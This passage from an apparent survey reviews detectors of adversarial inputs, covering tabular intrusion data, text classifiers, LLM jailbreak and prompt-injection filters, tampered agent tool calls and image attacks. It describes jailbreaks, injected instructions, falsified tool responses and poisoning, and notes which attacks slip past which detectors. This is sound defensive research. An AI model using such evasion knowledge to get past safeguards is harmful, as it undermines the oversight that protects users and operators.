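In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (2025), Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues studied models that look for anomalies such as electricity theft or bad air quality. One dataset records charging sessions with the six features listed earlier. The other has 11 features from sensors and controls in a simulated clean room. The attacker had the data but not the target model, so they created adversarial examples against a small neural network and used them on the target. The attacks altered only continuous features and kept each one within its valid range.

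The next table shows the share of anomalies that each target caught before and after PGD with a budget of 0.31.

| Target | Charging, clean | Charging, attacked | Clean room, clean | Clean room, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 92.1% | 68.5% | 97.8% | 85.1% |
| LightGBM | 89.2% | 65.6% | 96.3% | 85.1% |
| Random forest | 91.0% | 68.2% | 95.5% | 84.3% |
| XGBoost | 90.8% | 68.8% | 97.0% | 81.3% |
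| Multilayer perceptron | 92.7% | 79.0% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Second neural network | 72.5% | 60.0% | 47.8% | 48.5% |

All four tree-based models lost more performance than either network on both datasets, even though the attacker had used a network to build the adversarial examples. However, the networks already performed poorly on the clean room data, so their performance there could not fall much further.

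Meskini and colleagues trained CatBoost and a neural network to detect the altered inputs, using clean examples and adversarial ones with perturbation budgets of up to 0.3. They compared these with an isolation forest, a generative network that flags rows it can't reconstruct, and MANDA, which applies logistic regression to two measures of how well a prediction fits its surroundings. They also tried rounding or smoothing the input and checking whether the target model's prediction changed. The scores are F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. Each range covers all the attacks and versions tested.

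| Detector | Charging stations | Clean room |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
| MANDA | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
| Generative network | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| Isolation forest | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Rounding or smoothing | 0.08–0.52 | 0.00–0.79 |

A classical classifier beat a neural network at the same task by a wide margin on one dataset. CatBoost also did well on attacks missing from its training set, but this is a weak test of generalisation because all four attacks use the gradients of the same substitute network. Meskini and colleagues didn't test attacks that work without gradients.

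Broken relations between features could explain much of CatBoost's success. Energy delivered depends on charging speed and time, and the fee usually depends on energy. The attack kept each feature plausible on its own, but its rules did not keep the features consistent with each other. An attacker who adjusted the fee to match the altered energy might be much harder to catch.

CatBoost took less than 0.0001 seconds to run, and its reported energy use was less than 0.00004 kilowatt-hours (144 joules). At those limits, it would draw 1.4 megawatts, so the two figures must cover different amounts of work.

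The isolation forest's weak results match what Devos and colleagues found. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) nevertheless uses an isolation forest to screen traffic, then smooths the inputs and takes a majority vote among six classifiers. On this evidence, the screening layer would probably miss most small changes.

### Comparing whole tables before and after an attack

The study with the most datasets, *Towards automated detection of adversarial attacks on tabular data* (2023), tests for attacks across a set of rows rather than in individual inputs. Biczyk and Wawrowski attacked logistic regression, an SVM and XGBoost on 22 datasets, using HopSkipJump, ZOO and PermuteAttack, which searches for new values within each feature's usual range. They built a simplified copy of each model and used it to calculate eight measures for every row, such as the uncertainty of the prediction and the variety of labels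 among similar rows. They then tested whether each measure's distribution had changed after the attack.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, detected a significant change in 88% of cases for HopSkipJump, 81% for ZOO and 79% for PermuteAttack. Uncertainty was the most sensitive measure, at 95%. The Wilcoxon test detected changes in about 95% of cases for every attack, but it compares each altered row with its own original, which a defender doesn't have. Two of the eight measures also use the row's true label.

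These percentages measure how often a table with no attacked rows differed significantly from the same table after an attack on every row, so they are not detection rates. Biczyk and Wawrowski give no false alarm rate for ordinary changes over time, such as a new type of customer, and list distinguishing these changes from attacks as future work.

### Intrusion detectors that still catch altered attacks

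In network security, "detection rate" often means the share of malicious traffic that an intrusion detector catches, whether or not it recognizes that the traffic was altered. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports rates of 87.55% and 91.24% on two datasets for an ensemble trained on altered traffic and tested on traffic altered by a generative network. These rates appear to measure the share of intrusions caught.

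*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measured the same thing on a corrected version of the CICIDS2017 traffic data, with limits on how the attacker could change each flow. Under SimBA, an attack that alters one feature at a time, a random forest and XGBoost still caught more than 99% of malicious flows, while a small convolutional network caught only 7.1% to 31.5%, depending on the training run. A search designed for trees did little better than SimBA against the tree models. For the larger budget of 0.5, a solver proved that at least 98.8% of the flows could not be hidden from the forest by any permitted change, and at least 99.3% could not be hidden from XGBoost.

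This is almost the opposite of the earlier result on CICIDS2017, where HopSkipJump fooled both kinds of tree model about 98% of the time. The attack budgets and the versions of the data differ, so the constraints may explain only part of the difference. But where the constraints do limit the attacker this much, at most about 1% of the malicious flows are left for a separate adversarial-example detector to find.

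## Detection of adversarial text and prompts

An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness by 1%, but the smallest possible change to a sentence replaces, adds or deletes a character or a word. Text therefore has no perturbation budget in the sense used for images, and a detector has no small numerical change to measure. Attackers instead try to alter as few words as possible while keeping the grammar and meaning.

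Attacks on text classifiers, such as networks that label film reviews positive or negative, usually replace words with near-synonyms. Misspellings can also fool these networks, but spell checkers catch many of them.

Attacks on large language models often add a string of text to a request that the model would normally refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Prompt injection is a related attack in which the text contains instructions meant to override the developer's. A request with an added string resembles an ordinary adversarial example because it has a clean original. A jailbreak that a person wrote from scratch often has no clean original, so detecting it is closer to spam filtering.

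### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a detector for word replacements. It removes each word in turn, puts an "unknown word" marker in its place, and records the target model's scores. If y* is the category that the model predicts for the full text x, and f(x∖xᵢ) gives the scores without word i, the word-level differential reaction (WDR) is

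WDR(xᵢ) = f(x∖xᵢ)_{y*} − max_{y≠y*} f(x∖xᵢ)_y.

The margin measures how far the originally predicted label still leads the other labels after a word is removed. A negative margin means that removing the word changes the label. An attack that replaces only two or three words depends heavily on each of them, so removing one often restores the correct label. An ordinary review usually contains several words that support its label, so removing one is less likely to change it.

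In one example, a negative review called a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attacker changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the model then classified the review as positive.

| Word removed | WDR, original review | WDR, attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
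| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The detector sorts each text's values and pads the list with zeros to a fixed length. Sorting lets a decision tree test the first value regardless of which word produced it. A classical classifier then trains on lists from clean and attacked texts.

Mosca and colleagues compared six classifiers for detecting adversarial IMDb film reviews. They attacked DistilBERT, a compact language model, with PWWS, which chooses word replacements by their effect on the model's prediction. They trained each classifier on the same 1,500 clean and 1,500 attacked reviews and tested it on 1,360 more. The F1 score is an average over the clean and adversarial classes.

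| Classifier | F1 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| LightGBM | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| SVM | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| AdaBoost | 91.8% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Small neural network | 90.4% | 88.1% |

XGBoost, LightGBM and AdaBoost are all boosting methods. The F1 scores of the five classical methods are within 0.9 points of one another, and the standard error on a test set of this size is about 0.7 points, so the ranking is uncertain. Mosca and colleagues chose XGBoost for their other tests, with non-default settings of 29 trees, a depth of 3 and a learning rate of 0.34.

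XGBoost flagged 10.5% of the clean reviews. Lowering its decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 raised the detection rate to 98.4%, but it also raised this false alarm rate to 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues describe the drop in precision as small, but their precision figure appears to average the two classes. In the test set, where half the reviews were attacked, the share of flagged reviews that were adversarial fell from about 90% to 85%.

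### New attacks and new kinds of text

Mosca and colleagues then tested the IMDb detector on other attacks and datasets without retraining it. TextFooler replaces the most important words first, IGA evolves better replacements over many rounds, and BAE uses a language model to choose words that suit the context. AG News contains news articles in four categories, and RTMR contains short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The last column gives approximate values calculated from the other two.

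| Data and attack | F1 | Detection rate | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS (as in training) | 92.1% | 94.2% | 10% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% | 9% |
| IMDb, IGA | 88.5% | 95.5% | 18% |
| IMDb, BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% | 20% |
| AG News, PWWS | 93.1% | 96.1% | 10% |
| AG News, BAE | 81.0% | 95.4% | 33% |
| RTMR, PWWS | 74.1% | 85.1% | 36% |
| RTMR, BAE | 68.5% | 82.2% | 44% |

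The detection rate stays above 80% throughout, but the false alarm rate rises steeply. Mosca and colleagues attribute the weak RTMR results to the shortness of the reviews. The label of a short review may depend on one or two words even when nobody has altered the text.

Clean AG News articles triggered three times as many false alarms in the BAE test as in the PWWS test, possibly because of how the articles were selected. They were probably the originals of successful attacks. If BAE succeeds mainly on texts whose label already depends on very few words, those originals would resemble attacked texts, and the false alarm rate might be lower on a random sample of articles.

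The main competing detector, FGWS, looks for replacement words that are rarer than the words they replaced. It had a higher F1 than the WDR detector in only five of 28 settings. However, WDR takes a lot of computation because a 200-word review requires 200 extra runs of the target model. Mosca and colleagues left the problem of attackers who know about the detector for future work.

### Perplexity and prompt length

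A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to the model. For a text of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)].

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Jailbreak strings found by computer search often look like gibberish and have a much higher perplexity.

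Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, trained LightGBM on only two features, a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model, so that feature depends on a deep network even though LightGBM isn't one. Their data included about 175,000 ordinary prompts, attack prompts with strings from an automated search called GCG, and jailbreaks written by people.

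LightGBM caught 355 of the 359 valid GCG prompts in the test set. The reported scores imply one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. But the classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like normal text.

Prompt length helps detection because some ordinary prompts have even higher perplexity under GPT-2 than the attacks. These ordinary prompts tend to be very short, whereas a GCG prompt contains a full request plus a long added string. A decision tree can test for both high perplexity and length with two splits. LightGBM scored 94.2% on F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, compared with 87.2% for the best threshold on perplexity alone.

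Plain perplexity filters have since given mixed results on ordinary prompts. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that measured perplexity with the target model, Llama 2. It flagged 0.25% of instructions in the AlpacaEval dataset and 3.55% of questions in the QNLI dataset. It caught 98.6% of GCG prompts but none from AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may also trigger false alarms.

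Filters that flag surprising text work less well against attacks that read naturally. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tested this on 1,012 prompts from five attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to match the perplexities of three fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity separated the two sets about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.46 to 0.51 across six language models. That was largely a result of the matching, but it shows how little a perplexity filter can do when ordinary traffic resembles the attacks.

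Windowed perplexity divides the prompt into short blocks and uses the most surprising one, so an unusual passage doesn't disappear into the average. With the best block length for each model, its AUC was 0.77 to 0.91. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did better on most models by adding up small deviations along the prompt. At each token, they measured the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many next tokens seem plausible, and expressed it as a number Zₜ of standard units above a baseline. The running total is

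Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

A single odd word raises the total briefly, while twenty tokens that are each 0.5 units above the baseline raise it by 10. On one version of Llama 2, the reported results imply that this method caught about 84% of attacks and flagged 22% of ordinary prompts. Windowed perplexity caught about 83% of attacks but flagged 42% of ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts were unusually difficult by design, so false-alarm rates in everyday use should be lower.

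### Word counts and embeddings

A jailbreak detector doesn't need a language model. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, used TF-IDF, which counts each word in a prompt and gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. They compared this with features from BERT, a pretrained language network, and with a version of BERT trained further on detection. Their classifiers included extra trees, a variant of the random forest that chooses its thresholds partly at random. The paper gives no false alarm rates, but its accuracy and detection rates set an upper limit on them.

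| Features | Classifier | AUC | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Logistic regression | 0.954 | 84.8% | below 11.3% |
| Word counts | Extra trees | 0.986 | 95.7% | below 3.5% |
| Word counts | LightGBM | 0.987 | 93.3% | below 5.3% |
| BERT, unchanged | Logistic regression | 0.912 | 81.0% | below 16.2% |
| BERT, unchanged | Extra trees | 0.904 | 73.1% | below 17.4% |
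| BERT, unchanged | LightGBM | 0.906 | 78.4% | below 16.0% |
| BERT, trained further | BERT itself | 0.997 | 98.3% | below 1.6% |

All three classical classifiers did better with word counts than with the unchanged BERT features. Jailbreaks shared online reuse a distinctive vocabulary, and common keywords in this collection included "openai", "dan" (a popular jailbreak persona) and "ethical". A detector that relies on such words may miss a jailbreak with new wording. Hawkins and colleagues tested jailbreak types missing from the training data, but only with the further-trained BERT, which caught 92% to 100% of them.

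The scores may also be too high, because versions of the same prompt may appear in both the training and test sets. Hawkins and colleagues created extra versions of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms, and they describe no step to prevent this overlap.

Other studies use embeddings, in which a deep network represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 prompts, of which 23.5% were malicious. A random forest on OpenAI's embeddings did best, with an AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.726 for XGBoost and 0.637 for logistic regression. Its precision, recall and F1 were all about 0.87, which seems too high for that AUC.

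The figures are consistent if the AUC was calculated from yes-or-no predictions and the other measures are averages weighted by class size. In that case, the forest would have caught only about 56% of malicious prompts while flagging about 4% of benign ones. Labelling every prompt benign would have given a weighted recall of 0.76.

Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, also found that random forests worked best with most embeddings. A search over settings selected the default of 100 trees but limited their depth to 20. The results for a forest on embeddings from a model called Snowflake were:

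| Test set | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of their own data | 78.1% | 0.92% |
| ToxicChat | 18.7% | 0.24% |
| JailbreakHub | 95.7% | 0.42% |

NVIDIA, where Galinkin and Sablotny work, has released a detector of this type as *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*. The only evaluation result in its model card, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, is the one for JailbreakHub.

The JailbreakHub result probably includes prompts from the training data. The same researchers compiled JailbreakHub and the largest of the three training sets, which contained 1,405 jailbreaks. The forest trained on 80% of the pooled data. If it detected every JailbreakHub jailbreak in that 80% and missed 21.9% of the rest, as it did on the held-out data, it would miss 4.4% overall, close to the reported 4.35%. The held-out and ToxicChat results are therefore better guides to new jailbreaks.

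Even at a false alarm rate of 0.42%, a detector flags 4,200 of every million ordinary prompts. Because ordinary prompts far outnumber jailbreaks, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures detection at false alarm rates as low as 0.1%.

Classical classifiers can also use features that a language model extracts from a prompt. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026), a random forest did best on the test set, ahead of a decision tree, logistic regression and two boosting methods.

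### An SVM on the language model's first tokens

Candogan and colleagues' own detector uses token probabilities from the start of the target model's answer. For each of the first five tokens, it records the negative log probabilities of the 50 most likely candidates, and an SVM with an RBF kernel classifies the prompt from these 250 numbers. The model is usually confident about how to begin answering an ordinary prompt, whereas a jailbreak tends to spread the probability over more candidates.

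On Llama 2, the SVM detected 99.75% of GCG prompts and all AutoDAN prompts, while wrongly flagging 0.25% of ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval and none from QNLI. On Vicuna, it detected 99% of GCG prompts and 95.75% of AutoDAN prompts, but wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary prompts from each collection.

The Vicuna detector also flagged 67.6% of programming prompts, a type missing from its training data. Adding 200 examples to that data reduced the rate to 8.6%. Detection also depended on which attacks were in the training data. An SVM trained only on GCG prompts caught 98% of new GCG prompts but no AutoDAN prompts, and one trained only on AutoDAN prompts caught 98.5% of AutoDAN prompts but no GCG prompts.

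### Attacks in an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file system, a database or a web search. Many agents call their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each call contains arguments, such as the name of a file, and receives a response. An attacker who replaces the file name or falsifies the response can change the agent's behaviour without altering the user's prompt.

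Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested whether classifiers could tell attacked sessions from benign ones. Sentence-BERT, a pretrained deep network, turned each tool call's arguments and response into 768 numbers. Taking the average and maximum of each number over the session gave 1,536 features. The detector can be trained on these features without another deep model.

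Zavrak fixed the settings of four classical classifiers in advance, without tuning them. Most settings differed little from the defaults. Logistic regression kept C = 1, the random forest and XGBoost used 200 trees each, and all four classifiers gave extra weight to the rarer class. For comparison, Zavrak trained graph neural networks, which represent each call as a point and link consecutive or related calls. The table includes GraphSAGE, the graph network that Zavrak tested on all three datasets. Each cell gives the AUC, the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

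| Classifier | RAS-Eval | ATBench | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.975 / 92.7% / 7.1% | 0.758 / 64.3% / 27.4% | 0.986 / 94.4% / 8.6% |
| Random forest | 0.974 / 96.6% / 19.1% | 0.784 / 61.3% / 21.1% | 0.982 / 92.8% / 9.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 / 86.5% / 12.8% | 0.743 / 65.3% / 31.4% | 0.956 / 94.0% / 13.2% |
| Linear SVM | 0.891 / 77.7% / 18.0% | 0.729 / 59.9% / 29.4% | 0.952 / 94.0% / 16.8% |
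| GraphSAGE | 0.917 / 76.9% / 10.7% | 0.762 / 64.3% / 26.4% | 0.971 / 91.7% / 9.8% |

On RAS-Eval, XGBoost and the random forest clearly beat GraphSAGE, and logistic regression matched its AUC. Two other graph networks scored 0.902 and 0.891, and an ordinary neural network without the graph scored 0.896, so the links between calls added little information beyond the text. When GraphSAGE received only the tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments, its AUC on RAS-Eval fell to 0.640.

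RAS-Eval contains 80 tasks, and Zavrak kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. One graph network had an AUC of 0.891 on new tasks, but 0.992 when sessions from the same task could appear in both sets. The combined dataset had no such separation, so the higher scores on it may come partly from recognising familiar tasks.

Another weakness of RAS-Eval is that its benign sessions come from eight language models, but all its attacked sessions come from one, GLM-4-Flash, so a classifier could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak found that basic session data, such as tool names, couldn't identify the model, but acknowledged that the text of the calls still might. ATBench, a balanced set of hand-checked sessions, was much harder to classify. Even the random forest, which had the highest AUC, missed 39% of the attacks and flagged 21% of the benign sessions.

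Detection also depended on how much text the attacker changed. In one RAS-Eval test, GraphSAGE caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 36.8% of the 57 that altered arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding, although it can send the agent to the wrong file. All these detectors classify a session only after it ends, so they can help investigate an attack but can't block it.

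## Why reported detection rates differ

Published detection rates depend on the test as well as the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran one detector on two sets of PGD attacks against the same CIFAR-10 network, with the same perturbation budget. It detected 94% of the attacks made with that network's gradients, but only 3% of those made with a similar network's gradients.

The next table collects results from studies described earlier. Where a study compared several of the six classifiers on the same features, the table gives the lowest and highest scores. The measures vary between rows, so only scores within a row are directly comparable.

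| Study | Features | Attack | Lowest | Highest | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder and colleagues | Fourier magnitudes | FGSM | K-nearest neighbours, 72.5% accuracy | Logistic regression, 98.1% | Untuned |
| Yang and colleagues | 51 image statistics | FGSM | SVM, 97.8% accuracy | XGBoost, 99.75% | Preset |
| Uelwer and colleagues | One network's class scores | FGSM (VGG19) | SVM, 82.1% accuracy | – | Tuned |
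| Monteiro and colleagues | Two networks' probabilities | FGSM (CIFAR-10) | SVM, 93% accuracy | – | Apparently default |
| Gao | Change in confidence after a Wiener filter | FGSM | K-nearest neighbours, 36% detection | SVM, 66% | Tuned |
| Zhao and colleagues | Costs of second attacks | Attacks on MNIST | Random forest, 90.7% detection | K-nearest neighbours, 96.9% | Forest default, k = 100 |
| Mosca and colleagues | Effect of removing each word | PWWS | Random forest, 91.5% F1 | XGBoost, 92.4% | XGBoost not default |
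| Zavrak | Text embeddings | Attacks on agents | Linear SVM, AUC 0.891 | XGBoost, 0.975 | Preset, near default |

### Do features matter more than the classifier?

Researchers often assume that good features make the choice of classifier unimportant. Wang and colleagues, for example, considered their image features expressive enough for a simple SVM and treated the SVM as a minor part of the method.

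Changing the features often affected detection scores more than changing the classifier. Changing the classifier moved the score by about 1 point in the study by Mosca and colleagues, 2 points in Yang and colleagues' and 6 in Zhao and colleagues', where part of the gap came from different false alarm rates. In contrast, logistic regression scored at most 52.8% on Fourier phases but 98.1% on Fourier magnitudes, and the same ensemble of linear discriminants detected 67.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks with SPAM features and 90.9% with SRM. Dropping even the 14 least useful of Yang and colleagues' 51 features lowered performance on a mixture of attacks by about 5%.

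However, this comparison somewhat understates how much the choice of classifier matters relative to the choice of features. All six classifiers are reasonable methods, but a researcher can always widen the range of results across features by including a useless one.

The view also fails in some cases. On Fourier magnitudes, k-nearest neighbours scored 26 points below logistic regression. On Zavrak's embeddings, XGBoost's AUC was 0.084 above the linear SVM's, which is as large as the gain Hawkins and colleagues got by giving LightGBM word counts instead of BERT features. Gao's 30-point gap is the widest, but it was measured on only about 50 attacked images.

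*Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (2021) shows more clearly which classifiers differ. Its method runs several varied copies of each image through a network and uses a classifier to recover the correct label, so the results measure label recovery rather than detection. On CIFAR-10, the random forest and the SVM with an RBF kernel scored within 0.8 points of each other on every attack. The linear SVM scored up to 12.7 points below the random forest, and logistic regression up to 5.6 points below it.

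Features seem to matter more than the choice among forests, boosted trees and RBF SVMs. Linear models and k-nearest neighbours can perform much worse on the same features, but linear models sometimes do better. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) trained SVMs on a network's sorted class probabilities and up to 2,048 activations, and found that linear SVMs generalised better than those with other kernels. With that many features, a curved boundary can fit noise more easily.

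### Tuning and default settings

Few studies have trained the same detector with both tuned and default settings. Zhao and colleagues came close by testing k-nearest neighbours with both the default k of 5 and k = 100, but part of the gain from the larger k came from a looser threshold.

The table is not enough to answer the question, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Monteiro and colleagues' apparently untuned SVM beat Uelwer and colleagues' tuned one by 11 points on FGSM, but it received the outputs of two networks, and the attacks it had to detect stopped as soon as one network failed. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports about 98% accuracy for a tuned LightGBM detector on tabular data from 5G wireless networks. XGBoost with 500 trees had an F1 score of 0.982 on the same task, so the choice between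 the two made little difference.

Default thresholds can affect detection rates more than other default settings. Logistic regression normally labels an input adversarial if its probability exceeds 0.5. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests on Tiny-ImageNet, the density-and-uncertainty detector of Feinman and colleagues caught no adversarial images and raised no false alarms for seven of 17 attacks. The LID detector did the same for five. Both trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images, with the noisy ones labelled clean. If the three groups were the same size, labelling every image clean would be right two-thirds of the time, and a logistic regression with weak features would tend to do that. A lower threshold might have caught some of these attacks.

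### Eight detectors on four datasets

Aldahdooh and colleagues' review is useful because it tests eight detectors on the same networks and attacks. Five of the detectors make their final decision with a classical classifier:

- **KD+BU**, the detector of Feinman and colleagues, gives density and uncertainty to a logistic regression.
- **LID** gives its dimension estimates to a logistic regression.
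- **NSS** gives 18 statistics of natural images to a tuned SVM, trained only on PGD attacks of six sizes.
- **DNR** uses three SVMs to classify the picture from different layers and a fourth to combine them. It rejects the image if the fourth is unsure. All four use C = 1 and scikit-learn's default formula for γ.
- **NIC** trains one-class SVMs on each layer and on the relation between successive layers.

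The other three are feature squeezing, MagNet and SFAD. Feature squeezing flags an image if smoothing it or reducing its colour depth changes the network's scores too much. MagNet and SFAD use additional neural networks.

The attackers didn't know about the detectors. The table gives average detection and false alarm rates for attacks that used the target network's gradients.

| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
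|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 53.0% / 2.3% | 48.7% / 8.6% | 46.3% / 3.9% | 30.6% / 1.9% |
| LID | 76.1% / 1.2% | 58.5% / 10.8% | 67.1% / 10.0% | 45.9% / 8.1% |
| NSS | 77.2% / 0% | 54.2% / 0.5% | 47.9% / 6.6% | 44.8% / 21.9% |
| DNR | 67.2% / 10.0% | 34.5% / 10.0% | 27.2% / 10.0% | not tested |
| NIC | 99.8% / 10.1% | 85.7% / 10.0% | 78.7% / 10.1% | 100% / 10.1% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6% / 5.3% | 35.1% / 5.1% | 43.9% / 5.1% | 28.6% / 5.3% |
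| MagNet | 78.7% / 0.2% | 40.4% / 0.5% | 10.1% / 0.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| SFAD | 90.0% / 10.8% | 49.8% / 11.0% | 51.7% / 10.9% | 35.5% / 16.4% |

Every detector except NIC did best on MNIST, and those tested on Tiny-ImageNet did much worse there. The dataset is only part of the reason, because the FGSM attacks on MNIST were also stronger, changing pixels by 32 to 80 brightness levels compared with 8 or 16 on Tiny-ImageNet. More recently, *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) found the same order with smaller gaps. Its detector had an average AUC of 0.998 on MNIST, 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and 0.945 on CIFAR-100.

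NIC's perfect score on Tiny-ImageNet is doubtful. Its final SVM uses ν = 0.1, which lets about 10% of its training images fall outside the boundary. NIC's false alarm rates are within 0.12 points of 10% on all four datasets, closer than expected from random samples of new images. This would happen if the review measured false alarms on the images used to train the final SVM. Some of the layer SVMs also use γ = 1 with up to 5,000 features, which can make the similarity between any two different images almost zero. These SVMs might then reject every new image, whether clean or attacked.

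Detection rates depend as much on the source of the attack as on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, LID's average detection rate was 67% for attacks using the target's gradients, 89% for attacks that need no gradients, and 30% for attacks transferred from a similar network. This supports Lu and colleagues' finding that LID fails on transferred attacks. NSS uses only the image, and its average barely changed with transfer, from 48% to 47%. But it detected only 23% of the attacks that need no gradients, which look less like the PGD examples it was trained on.

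One of those attacks only rotates and shifts the image. NSS detected 99.9% of such attacks on SVHN but 0.06% on Tiny-ImageNet, although it used the same 18 statistics and the same kind of classifier for both datasets.

### Attack strength and detectability

A stronger attack usually changes the data more, which makes it easier to detect. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) measured this trade-off for poisoning, in which the attacker adds false records to the training data. Poisoned records aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, but attackers who use adversarial examples face a similar trade-off.

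The target was LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero and so selects which features to use. An existing attack places a false record x where it most increases the model's error, W(x). Frederickson and colleagues subtracted a penalty for looking unusual:

W′(x) = W(x) − φΛ(x).

Λ measures how much x looks like an outlier, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about this. In the tested version, Λ is zero if x lies within a chosen distance of a real record and infinite otherwise, so the attacker can do as much damage as possible within that distance. They also considered a penalty based on the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, but it jumps when the kth neighbour changes, and the search often got stuck.

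One study tested data-poisoning attacks on datasets of spam emails, credit applications and congressional votes. Each test mixed two poisoned records with 40 real ones and looked for outliers using a distance threshold, a one-class SVM, an isolation forest and local outlier factor (LOF). Every method except LOF gave the original attack's records the highest outlier scores on all three datasets. When the attack included a penalty and a distance limit of 1, the poisoned records almost never had the highest score and usually scored much lower.

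In a test on artificial data, one poisoned record among 50 clean ones lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. The defender could prevent most of this loss by discarding records too far from their nearest neighbour. With limits of 1, 3 and 5 units, the attacker could lower accuracy only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9%, respectively. On the real datasets, outlier scores generally rose as the attacker allowed greater distances.

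Frederickson and colleagues suggest that equally damaging attacks are easier to detect when the target is more robust, because the attacker has to make larger changes. They tested only one kind of target, so their experiments don't establish this.

For adversarial examples, several studies find the same general trade-off:

- *The Odds are Odd* (2019) weakened attacks by keeping each pixel's change with probability q and discarding the rest. The weaker attacks fooled the network less often and were harder to detect.
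- *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) attached a neural detector to the target network. Its accuracy exceeded 80% for every attack that cut the network's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%.
- *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) reliably detected all attacks with ε of 8 or more. Some PGD attacks with ε of 4 or less badly misled the network without detection.

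In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), human observers also did poorly on small perturbations but identified over 80% of altered images at ε = 8/255. A detector that works only on perturbations of that size may add little where a person already checks the images.

However, some detectors get worse as attacks get stronger. The next table orders Aldahdooh and colleagues' detection rates for PGD on CIFAR-10 by the largest L2 change each budget allows.

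| PGD budget | Largest L2 change | LID | NSS | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.25 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 7.4% | 73.6% |
| L2, 0.3125 | 0.31 | 51.8% | 8.8% | 67.1% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 78.0% | 13.7% | 45.4% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 94.4% | 57.1% | 8.2% |
| L∞, 16/255 | 3.48 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 0.2% |

NSS had a false alarm rate of 6.6%, so it did little better than chance on the smallest attacks. LID's false alarm rate was 17% to 23% in the first three rows and below 2% in the last two. Feature squeezing shows the opposite trend, working better on weak attacks than on strong ones, because it relies on the network's output changing when the image is smoothed. A weak attack leaves the image near the decision boundary, where slight smoothing can restore the original label, while a strong attack pushes it so far into the wrong category that smoothing barely affects the scores.

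### Attacks missing from the training data

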